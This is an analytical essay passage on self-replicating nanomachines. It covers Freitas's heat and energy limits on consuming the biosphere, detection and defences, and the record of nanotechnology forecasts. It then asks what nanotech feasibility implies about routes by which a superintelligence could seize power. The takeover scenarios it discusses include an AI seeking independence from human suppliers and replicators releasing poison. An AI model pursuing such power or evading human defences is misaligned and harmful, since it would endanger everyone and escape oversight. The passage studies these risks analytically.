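| 15 hours | Many algae | 9 weeks |

The table is misleading because a doubling time describes how a small population grows while it has everything it needs. The algae in the bottom row have existed for more than a billion years but have never outweighed the rest of life, because they run short of light or nutrients and other organisms eat them.

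But the early part of the table is realistic, and it is bad for a defender. The whole population weighs only about a kilogram after 50 doublings, so half of the time to disaster passes while there is almost nothing to detect.

Distance slows the spread only a little. Wind averages about 10 metres a second, so machines drifting from one place would need three or four weeks to reach the far side of the world. A colony that can grow only at its edge also grows much more slowly than one that keeps doubling. Freitas calculates that an attacker could remove most of this delay by releasing machines in many places at once.

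### Sunlight, fuel and waste heat

The last few doublings need so much energy that the doubling time stops mattering. Freitas, following Drexler, assumes that building a kilogram of machine by ordinary, wasteful methods takes about 100 megajoules, while burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 megajoules. Living things are about 23 per cent carbon by weight, so they could supply enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. The final doubling would make half of that mass and need about 6 × 10²² joules.

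Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the final doubling would use all of it for four days. Real machines would capture much less. Freitas calculates that if they covered all the land and turned 30 per cent of the visible light into useful power for eight hours a day, they would collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. At that rate, the final doubling would take nearly four months.

Living things are a faster source of energy than sunlight. Freitas estimates that a square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, from which a machine could recover roughly 100 megajoules, or ten times what a sunny day delivers to the same area. But each kilogram yields only about 10 megajoules and contains enough carbon for 0.23 kilograms of machine, which would take 23 megajoules to build. On these figures, the replicators would have to get more than half of their energy from sunlight,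 even if they could burn the living matter and keep its carbon.

Whatever fuel they burned would also heat the planet. A warm object gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting hotter. Freitas uses this to calculate the shortest possible time for the last doubling:

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *P*)

Here *E* is the heat the machines release in that doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is the highest surface temperature allowed, *P* is the power of the sunlight, *ε* is how well the surface radiates, and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The denominator is the heat the planet can radiate at temperature *T*, minus what the sun already supplies. For a rise of 4 °C, the denominator is about 10¹⁶ watts, or about 500 times the power humanity now uses.

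Freitas's results depend on how much energy the machines waste. His model leaves out greenhouse gases, so the surface temperature starts at 281 K (8 °C).

| Surface temperature | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram | 10 megajoules per kilogram | 100 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 14 hours | 2 months | 20 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

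The paper's summary says replicators would take twenty months to consume the biosphere with a temperature rise of 4 °C, which is probably several times too long. The table's values imply that Freitas assumed 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of the biosphere, or 5 × 10²³ joules in all. But by his own estimate, burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, and any sunlight the machines used would have warmed the Earth anyway. With that smaller amount of heat, they would take between two and four months for the same temperature rise. His general conclusion still holds, because faster machines would make the planet hotter.

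Copying faster would not let the machines exceed this limit. Machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would reach the limit for 300 K when their total mass was 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, about 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. After that, they could release only a fixed amount of heat per second and therefore build only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

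Very slow replicators might not outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to do so.

### Machines on the seabed, in the air and on rock

Freitas also considered replicators that first multiply somewhere other than on land plants. He concluded that a watchful defender could detect all of them early, but his numbers support this much better in some cases than in others.

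Methane trapped under the seabed contains about ten times as much carbon as all living things, and machines could multiply there before coming ashore. Freitas proposed detecting them by their heat. He calculated that 20,000 tonnes of them, spread over the ocean floor, would release 0.005 watts per square metre and noticeably warm the water just above. That can't be right, because this is only a tenth of the roughly 0.05 watts per square metre that his paper says already flows up from the Earth's interior. He also assumed that heat moves through seawater only by conduction, which ignores mixing. Searching mud samples for the machines might still work, but they would lie among a similar number of living cells.

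Replicators in the air could take carbon from carbon dioxide and power from sunlight. They would stop doubling once they shaded one another. Freitas calculated that the smallest version he considered practical could block out the sun in 2.0 days, and that sunlight would dim by 1 per cent only three and a half hours before then. Using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days.

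Better instruments would add little warning. Freitas suggested that dust monitors might one day detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final number, which is a millionth of the number needed to dim the sun by 1 per cent. At the growth rate he used, this would give about fourteen hours' warning before darkness instead of three and a half. The monitor would also have to pick out about five machines among the 20 million dust particles that a cubic metre of air holds even in quiet countryside.

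Machines made from rock would spread the slowest. Silicon, aluminium and iron are plentiful, but most rocks are fully oxidised and hold almost no fuel, so sunlight would be the only large source of energy. Freitas calculated that these machines would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, by which time they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of all the land. A defender who took regular samples would have plenty of time to notice them.

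### The 2025 correction

Freitas gave his airborne replicators thick shielding because he assumed that one radiation hit would disable a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares call that assumption false in their 2025 supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Shielding took up about 99 per cent of the volume of the machine that darkened the sky in two days. In Freitas's equations, copying time is proportional to a machine's radius, so the same machine without shielding would darken the sky in about 11 hours. Some shielding might still be necessary, because a machine that survives one hit may not survive a thousand.

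Yudkowsky and Soares now call the paper's result a "middling estimate", because some of its assumptions make replicators too slow and others may make them too fast. They suggest, without giving a calculation, that the true minimum time for one machine and its copies to consume the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost certainly not three years. Their main text also combines two of the cases when it describes airborne machines that black out the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere", since Freitas's estimate of two days covers only the darkening.

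Correcting the shielding does not change the limit on heat. If replicators burned the whole biosphere in three hours, they would release about fifty times as much power as the sun delivers to Earth, and Freitas's formula gives a surface temperature near 480 °C. The biomass they feed on would catch fire long before the surface got that hot. Three hours is therefore possible only if the machines release very little heat, around the 0.1 megajoules per kilogram in the table's first column. Drexler thought such efficiency possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that would achieve it. Thirty days is more plausible, though by the same formula it would still warm the surface by about 15 °C.

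The energy wasted per kilogram is the most important assumption, because its plausible values differ by a factor of a thousand and the time replicators need to spread changes in proportion. Copying speed matters a great deal until the population reaches the heat ceiling, and very little afterwards. Shielding and size matter most in the air, where small machines collect carbon and light faster for their weight.

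### Watching for heat

Freitas recommended continuous infrared satellite surveillance to detect hot spots, and regular sampling of soil, sea and air. He also called for research on defences and an immediate international ban on building machines that forage and copy themselves. The ban would exempt computer simulations and biological research.

Heat is a good signal because an attacker can't convert the biosphere quickly without producing it. Monthly averages of the Earth's temperature normally vary by a few tenths of a degree, so a four-degree rise would be obvious. Satellites could detect local heat, such as a burning forest, much sooner than a rise that large in the global average.

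But this protection works only against an attacker who needs a large mass of machines. Yudkowsky and Soares describe replicators that drift through the air until almost everybody has inhaled one, and then all release a poison at the same moment. Such a population would weigh so little that no satellite could detect its warmth. Freitas had recognised the problem of attackers who multiply quietly first and do their damage later in 2000, and proposed searching for the machines directly. He calculated that a defender would need 10²¹ microscopic monitors to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. The monitors would occupy about 1,000 cubic metres in total and use 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large power stations. This is physically possible, but the defender would first need molecular nanotechnology as good as the attacker's.

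### Active shields

Drexler had proposed defences of this kind in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined microscopic machines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body, and called the system an active shield to distinguish it from a fixed wall. The shield would have to be in place before dangerous replicators existed. He admitted that designing one would be harder than ordinary engineering, because the designers would have to prepare for anything that intelligent opponents could build.

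Freitas gives a condition for containing replicators. If a defending machine takes time *d* to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator takes time *T* to copy itself, the defenders need at least *d*/*T* times the replicators' mass. If *T* is 1,000 seconds and *d* is 10 seconds, defenders weighing 1 per cent as much as the replicators would be enough. If *d* were a day, the defenders would have to weigh about 86 times as much as the replicators. An attacker can lengthen *d* considerably by making the replicators hard to find or hard to tell from natural microbes.

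He also argues that defenders would not overheat the planet themselves, because disabling a complicated machine usually takes less energy and skill than building one, much as a small missile can sink a large ship. This is a sensible generalisation but not a law of physics, and defenders would still have to find the replicators before they could disable them.

Freitas and Merkle concluded in 2004 that effective countermeasures should be possible but would take a great deal of work. They opposed banning research into molecular nanotechnology because they thought a ban would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defence. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had objected in 2000 that a shield would itself be very dangerous because it might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as the immune system does in some diseases. Freitas's plan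 partly answers this objection because its defenders cannot copy themselves, so a fault in them would not multiply, but somebody would have to manufacture all of them in advance.

### Manufacturing without free-roaming replicators

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular nanotechnology could deliver its economic benefits without free-roaming replicators. Nanofactories could multiply exponentially by building one another, without any machine that could move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Each factory would depend on people for its feedstock, power and instructions. Drexler said at the time that runaway replicators were physically possible but could not be built with the tools of the day.

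Phoenix and Drexler make a good case that an accident is avoidable. A nanofactory outside its building couldn't run, because it would have no supply of power or materials. They also thought that people would have little incentive to build a dangerous replicator on purpose, since it would be very difficult and other weapons would be easier to make, but they still wanted governments to prohibit such machines.

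Both parts of that argument depend on what builders choose to do. Most companies and armies would probably choose as Phoenix and Drexler expected, but an AI that wanted to survive without human suppliers would have the incentive they thought was missing. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the move away from replicators was largely political and that defenders would still need them to fight hostile ones.

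### Defenders with similar technology

A more recent argument is that defenders would also have advanced tools. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. The scenario lists nanobots as an emerging technology by then. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everybody else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

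His worked example is disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. Together they would cut it eighteenfold, enough to stop any airborne disease that exists today, because an outbreak dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person. A replicator that feeds on air or plants doesn't need patients, so filters could protect the people behind them without slowing its growth. His argument about deterrence applies better to replicators. An AI that already holds a strong position might not attack if there were a high chance that the attack would partly fail.

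Buterin argues that such defences work only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that provide physical security, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. These conditions depend on how people distribute power and technology before the attack, not on physical limits.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo agrees that a rival AI on humanity's side could foil any particular method of attack. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, and thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. Tom Davidson thinks six months would matter less, because both defences and a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out that in the scenario, AIs allied with the attacker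 would make the defensive technology, and could make it badly or leave it unfinished.

Replicators would make a lead more valuable than in Davidson's picture, because they build their own infrastructure. If two sides had identical machines that doubled every hour and one side started a day earlier, it would have about 17 million times as many machines as the other while both were growing freely. Defenders with the same technology would not be much better off unless they had already built their stock of machines. The heat ceiling would eventually give latecomers a chance to catch up, since the attacker's machines would stop doubling while theirs continued. But on Freitas's figures for a copying time of 100 seconds, the attacker would by then have about 50 million tonnes of machines.

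## How past forecasts about nanotechnology have fared

Anyone who wants to build defences in advance needs to know how much time there is. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology have predicted dates for its arrival since the early 1990s, while critics have said that it will take much longer or never happen. Several of the predicted dates have now passed.

### Dates from the optimists

Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes a Senate hearing at which Al Gore asked Drexler when nanotechnology would happen, and explains that Drexler hated to predict how long people would take to do anything. But in a 1993 item in *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He said devices would shrink to the size of molecules, and a million of the supercomputers of 1993 would fit in a pocket. In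 2015, a good phone could do about as much arithmetic per second as one of those supercomputers, or at most a few.

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, also based his forecast on miniaturisation. He calculated that the features of manufactured devices were shrinking about fourfold in length every decade, and so expected "full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s, when molecular assembly would help to fight poverty and disease. Chip features kept shrinking, but this brought nobody much closer to an assembler. Chip makers project finer patterns of light onto silicon and etch away the unwanted material, which doesn't require them to learn how to put a single molecule in a chosen place.

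In *Major Technologies*, an email of January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology a wild card that could arrive at any time, and predicted that its first uses would be entirely destructive. In an essay from the same period, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and gave Drexler's estimate at the time as 2013. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. Nobody had it by the end of 2020, so the outcome fell outside his 95 per cent range.

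These estimates led him to try to speed up AI. He expected AI around 2020 if progress continued at its current rate, and thought that weapons based on nanotechnology would come first and probably destroy humanity. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post, quotes a 1999 message in which he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, writes that this fear was a substantial part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology, so the organisation's priorities were based partly on a wrong guess about which would come first.

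Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to show a particular bias, and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. Yudkowsky has also disavowed his work from before 2003, but he kept one idea from the essay that Garfinkel quotes. He wrote that if somebody had a time machine, 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would give us nanotechnology overnight. The missed dates show that people had not found a route to nanotechnology by 2010, but they don't test whether there is a short route for someone who already knows it.

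The Nanofactory Collaboration published a four-stage timeline. The group planned to build diamond structures by mechanosynthesis, then assemble parts under computer control, then run many assembly lines in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. According to titotal, it expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

People outside Drexler's circle gave similar dates. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* quotes a 2006 interview in which Mihail Roco, a key architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, said that advanced applications such as artificial organs and nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. He did not say that the robots would be made of diamond, and his range runs until 2036.

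### Sceptics, and the record so far

Smalley predicted in 2001 that Drexler's robots would never exist, because fingers made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to position individual atoms.

In 2023 titotal wrote that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", though it might revive if somebody found a better way to image the surface. Separately, titotal judged that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. A reader commented that at least two private companies were working on molecular manufacturing. One of them must have been well advanced, because CBN reported placing carbon on silicon less than three years later.

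The table gives the main forecasts and what had happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Claim | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman, 1959 | The principles of physics do not rule out placing atoms one by one | Permitted | Confirmed on a few surfaces |
| Drexler, 1986 | Engineers will be able to design proteins that fold predictably | Reachable, no date | Came true |
| Drexler, 1993 | Devices of molecular size around 2015 | Reachable | Missed |
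| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Reachable | Missed |
| Smalley, 2001 | Tools will often be unable to release an atom in the right place, and nobody can avoid this | Permitted | False for CBN's germanium tool on prepared silicon |
| Smalley, 2001 | Self-replicating molecular robots will never exist | Permitted | None exists, but no date can confirm "never" |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Molecular assembly in practical use by the 2020s | Reachable | Not yet, with three years of the decade left |
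| National Research Council, 2006 | Nobody can reliably predict how well such factories would work | Workable | Still true |
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | First three stages by 2023 | Reachable | Missed all three |
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | Commercial nanofactories by 2030 | Reachable | Open, but far behind |
| titotal, 2023 | Research is "fairly dead" | Reachable | Wrong |
| titotal, 2023 | Nanofactories at least 60 years away at the current pace | Reachable | Untested |

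Drexler and his supporters were too early in every forecast whose date has passed. Optimists did better with undated forecasts, such as Feynman's that people would arrange individual atoms and Drexler's that they would design proteins. Experimenters could check only one point in Smalley's case against molecular assemblers, and he was wrong about it. No experiment has yet settled whether a complete assembler would work.

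Each side also tended to treat evidence about one question as evidence about another. Kurzweil used the strength of Drexler's designs to predict the decade in which people would be using them, while Smalley concluded that such machines were physically impossible because no one knew how to build them.

titotal's two judgements deserve separate treatment. Carbon pairs on silicon do not refute a forecast about nanofactories, which nobody can settle until 2083 unless one appears sooner. But they do cast doubt on the "current pace" behind it, because titotal did not know about CBN's unpublished work. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* dates the private project that became CBN to 2009. Freitas and Merkle, in *Nanofactory Roadmap*, list three planning reports that date from 2008 to 2010 but came out only in 2025.

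The hidden work does not make the optimists' timetable plausible, though. If the project began in 2009, it took about 17 years to publish its first carbon structures, and those were built on silicon, an easier surface than diamond. Commercial nanofactories by 2030 would require completing all the remaining stages in four years.

The optimists also tend to choose dates a similar number of years away. The date Drexler gave in 1993 was 22 years away, and Kurzweil's decade began 17 years after he wrote. Hall, in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, told supporters of the Foresight Institute to expect major effects from nanotechnology and AI in the next decade or two. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, found that forecasts of AI also tended to put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when people made them. Experts did no better than anyone else. Forecasters may favor dates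 about 20 years away because that leaves time to solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

But AI also shows the risk of dismissing a technology because its proponents predicted it too early. Within about ten years of that paper, AI systems were improving very quickly. Repeated missed dates are good evidence against the next date from the same people, but much weaker evidence that the technology will never arrive.

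None of these dates sets a limit on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky assumed in his 2000 forecast that no smarter-than-human mind would appear first, and titotal assumed in estimating 60 years that research would continue at its current rate.

### Clarke's maxim

In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

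Drexler ended his 2003 open letter to Smalley by quoting Smalley's own remark about scientists' predictions. As Kurzweil reports it, Smalley had said that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, but one who calls it impossible is probably wrong.

Nanotechnology offers very few cases for testing either rule. Feynman was 41 when he said that physics allowed people to place single atoms, and he was right. Smalley was 58 and a Nobel laureate when he said that sticky fingers were unavoidable, and CBN's tools have shown that he was wrong about that. Both cases fit Clarke's maxim, but Smalley's larger claim about robots remains open. The maxim does not cover Jones and Moriarty, because neither called anything impossible. They argued that the machines would be very hard to build and might not work well, and their objections have lasted better than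 Smalley's.

Smalley's version fits the record better than Clarke's because it covers timing. A reader in 1993 who followed Clarke's rule would have trusted a distinguished scientist who said that assemblers were possible, but the rule would have given that reader no reason to doubt the 2015 date.

### Which denials people remember

Clarke's "very probably wrong" is a claim about how often such denials fail, and nobody has counted them. The cases that come to mind are a biased sample. When Kurzweil answered Smalley, his examples were all denials that had failed. He mentioned people who had doubted heavier-than-air flight, and critics who had doubted that worldwide computer networks, or viruses spreading across them, were feasible. He also mentioned Garry Kasparov, who in 1990 scoffed at the idea that a chess computer could beat him and lost to one in 1997.

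Correct claims that something is impossible get less attention than mistaken ones, because they leave no invention, such as the aeroplane, for people to see. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to the ancient ruler-and-compass problems of squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians later proved that all three problems are impossible to solve, and no perpetual motion machine has ever worked. Chemists who said that no chemical reaction would turn lead into gold were also right.

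Selective memory can greatly distort scientists' apparent record. Suppose scientists make 100 claims of impossibility and 90 are correct. If people remember all ten wrong claims but only nine of the correct ones, the scientists will seem to have been wrong more than half the time, rather than one time in ten.

It is more useful to judge a claim that something is impossible by its basis. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, however clever its design, and no chemical reaction can turn another element into gold. Smalley's argument applied only to machines that need a finger for every atom, which Drexler's designs did not. This test is imperfect, because the French Academy of Sciences rejected perpetual motion machines decades before physicists established conservation of energy, and had to rely partly on a long history of failed attempts. But past failures alone are much weaker evidence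 when few people have tried, as with mechanosynthesis in 2001.

Selective memory affects forecasts of success as well. A commenter on *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* warns that members of a community tend to recall its flashy correct predictions and forget the others. The post's author compares such members to amateur investors who pick shares and never check their results against the market. Failed forecasts can also be remembered selectively. Some in the table survive largely because somebody later quoted them to embarrass the forecaster, so the proportion that failed is not a fair estimate of how often such people are wrong.

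### Whether money explains the delay

Supporters also say the dates were missed because hardly anyone funded the work. Freitas and Merkle complained in 2004 that no country had a programme to design an assembler and no university had a related project. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or about $3.8 million in total. It based its timeline on funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. The United States was spending billions on other kinds of nanotechnology during this period.

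In an undated essay, the Foresight Institute also made its forecast conditional on the level of effort. A major, well-funded effort that tried many routes at once might produce limited laboratory prototypes in a decade. The writer did not expect such an effort, and so put the date at 2030 or even 2040, comparing the situation to waiting for a Moon landing without the Apollo programme.

The comparison with the Apollo programme makes nanotechnology look more mature than it was. When Apollo began, rockets had already put satellites into orbit, so engineers knew that the basic method worked. In nanotechnology, nobody showed until 2026 that a designed tool could place carbon where its makers wanted it.

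The field was neglected partly for ordinary commercial reasons. One blogger argues that investors stay away because the research might take 10 to 20 years, and because whoever built the first assembler would struggle to keep the profits, since others could use early assemblers to make better ones. There was some private money, and MIT Technology Review reported that the startup Zyvex intended to build Drexler's assembler. But the work offered few products to sell along the way.

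Neglect and difficulty are hard to separate, because investors avoid projects that look too difficult. The two best-documented efforts support different explanations. Moriarty's group gave up on diamond with most of its grant unspent, because the surface was too difficult to image, though more money might have bought better instruments. Private investors backed CBN for many years, and it succeeded where unfunded theorists could not have.

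Lack of funding probably explains part of the delay, but it cannot support the optimists' dates, because a forecast that depends on money which never arrives is almost impossible to refute. The explanation matters for arguments about AI because a determined builder with plenty of money would not suffer from neglect, but would still face blunt tips and surfaces that nobody can image. Giving CBN's tool molecules to several well-funded laboratories would help show whether neglect or technical difficulty is the larger obstacle. If the laboratories quickly added new reactions, that would point to neglect, whereas years spent preparing surfaces would point to difficulty.

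## What the feasibility of one technology shows about all the others

If well-funded laboratories worked on CBN's tools for years and finally showed that nobody could ever build an assembler, they would rule out one of the many ways people fear a superintelligence could gain power. To conclude that a superintelligence could not overpower people, one would also have to believe that nanotechnology was its only route to power or that every other route would fail.

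If assemblers turned out to be easy to build, a superintelligence would have one very strong option, but it would not be all-powerful. It still could not send a signal faster than light or build anything without energy and raw materials, and waste heat would limit how fast its machines could consume the biosphere. Even researchers who take very fast AI progress seriously accept such limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes feedback loops in which AI designs better software and chips, and robots help build more chips. In simple models, these loops lead to infinite progress, which Forethought calls implausible because progress will eventually run into limits.

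Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible does not settle how many options a superintelligence has. It could still be evidence about the other options, but readers of titotal's 2023 post disagreed about how strong that evidence would be.

### Boilers and saboteurs

One reader commented that an AI would not need diamondoid machines because highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone. Another objected that when the favourite mechanism behind a claim fails and somebody supplies a new one, people should lower their confidence in the claim at least somewhat. The objector imagined Alice, who warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, shows that the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but the passengers now have a reason to trust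 her less.

Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that the theory had always been sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. To bring the story closer to the AI case, one of them made the saboteur MacGyver, a television hero who improvises devices from whatever is at hand. Alice warns that MacGyver plans to sink the ship, and gives blowing up the boilers as an example of how he might do it. Bob argues at length that the boilers would be hard to blow up. The defender would think an explosion less likely, but would not measurably change the probability that the ship sinks, since MacGyver would look for another way.

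The objector agreed that the change should be small but denied that it should be zero. Suppose the people who fear MacGyver list the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship, and all ten prove unworkable. Everyone should then worry less, because these were the best ways anybody could find. If ten failures together reduce the worry, one failure must reduce it a little. The defender answered that "measurably" was meant literally, so an estimate of 56.4 per cent before Bob's post would still be 56.4 per cent after it.

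Suppose that MacGyver certainly wants to sink the ship and has ten equally promising, independent ways to do it. For his total chance of success to be 56.4 per cent, each must have about an 8 per cent chance of working. Ruling out one lowers the total to 52.6 per cent, an easily measurable drop. He would need more than 360 such ways before losing one changed the total by less than a tenth of a point. But if the doubt is mostly about whether he wants to sink the ship, and he would almost certainly find a way, then the boilers hardly matter. The defender therefore needs evidence that the other routes are very numerous or very good.

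titotal made a similar complaint in another discussion. Yudkowsky had spent two decades on the subject and still used nanotechnology as his standard plan, so if that plan is unworkable, perhaps all such plans are. But Yudkowsky had another reason for choosing it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he explains that he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in detail what it could do. An example that is easy to analyse need not be the most likely to succeed, so its failure counts for less than the failure of the best plan would.

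titotal also asked what could ever refute the claim that an AI would think of something else. Imagine someone who says that a newly started AI, sealed in a box, could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by creating a burst of gamma rays. After seeing a proof that this would not work, the person replies that the AI is much smarter than people and would find another way. That reply is bad because almost nothing could achieve such a result from inside a box in a minute. It is more reasonable when the goal is a broad one, such as gaining power over several years, that people have already reached in many ways.

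The reply is also hard to test if its supporters will not give examples. One commenter declined to explain which engineered bacteria would be dangerous, because the explanation might help someone make them. Another then claimed to know how to stop any engineered bacteria, and declined to explain for the same reason. A more useful suggestion was to let a sceptic examine such arguments in private, provided the sceptic had the right expertise and both sides trusted them.

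### Five routes to power

Suppose a superintelligence has five possible, independent routes to power, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If researchers rule out one route, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why losing one of several good independent routes makes only a modest difference.

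Real routes are probably not independent. Yudkowsky's path to nanotechnology and many schemes for engineering new germs require an AI to design something complicated that works after very few experiments. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI has this ability. If it does, each of the five routes has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it does not, they all fail. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 49 per cent, because half the time they all fail.

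Now suppose one route fails and nobody knows why. The failure was more likely if the AI lacked the ability, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it has the ability drops from 50 to 29 per cent. The chance that at least one of the other four routes works drops to 28 per cent.

| Assumption about the routes | What people learn | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One route fails | 83% | 76% |
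| All need the same ability | One route fails, for an unknown reason | 49% | 28% |
| All need the same ability | One route fails, for a reason that affects only that route | 49% | 49% |
| All need the same ability | The AI lacks the ability | 49% | 0% |

The reason for a failure can therefore matter much more than the failure. If diamond gears collapsed into graphite, that would count against one kind of machine but tell us almost nothing about computer hacking. If nobody could design any complicated molecular system without years of testing, an AI would lose many options at once.

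An AI that lacked the ability would probably not lose all five routes. Suppose only three of them need it, while the other two use existing methods and each have an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one route works is then 74 per cent, and it falls to 51 per cent if the AI turns out to lack the ability.

Success with nanotechnology can also be evidence about the other routes. If every route needs the same ability, an AI that succeeds must have it, and the chance that at least one of the other four routes would work rises from 49 to 97 per cent. This holds only if the AI needed few experiments. If human chemists build an assembler after decades in the laboratory, they will have shown that the machine works, but not that an AI could build one with few experiments.

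In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed much more about diamondoid machines than about machines made of any material. Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at 80 per cent, while titotal put it between 0 and 10 per cent. For machines made of any material, Kokotajlo gave 95 per cent to something dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life. titotal gave more than 95 per cent to a weaker claim, that something self-copying could be more impressive than bacteria and viruses, but had no idea how much more impressive.

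Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that a million superintelligences would build some powerful nanofactory within a few years, including only about a 5 per cent chance of a diamondoid one. On those figures, proving diamondoid factories impossible would lower the 50 per cent to about 47. Evidence that the experiments must take decades would lower it much further, and titotal's doubts about the schedule are mostly about how long they would take.

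### Whether the argument about AI risk needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, argues at length that nanotechnology is feasible, but says that this guess "isn't critical" to the book. The book's takeover story does not give the AI any general ability to build with atomic precision, whether through ribosomes or through mechanosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could give it an immediate win. They expect a superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, but they left that advantage out of the story because they think the AI could win without it.

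*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that modest advantages have often been decisive. It gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. It also estimates how fast a machine could think on existing hardware. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's worth of thinking in 53 minutes.

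MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that AI has many possible advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of several would be enough. That argument is about how AI could quickly outperform people at science and engineering, and does not directly show that there are many independent ways to turn better thinking into power. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, writing as So8res, makes the broader claim that most possible outcomes are disastrous and that people would have to find a narrow path between them. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. Having many ways to fail supports a figure that high only if they do not all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

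Other writers have similar worries without assuming any exotic technology. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky says he thinks AIs no more capable than people would threaten civilisation if they were about as numerous as the human population and were trying to disempower it. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* predicts that AI strategists will use drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots, and dismisses nanotechnology as an unnecessary "magical" extra. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's essay, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

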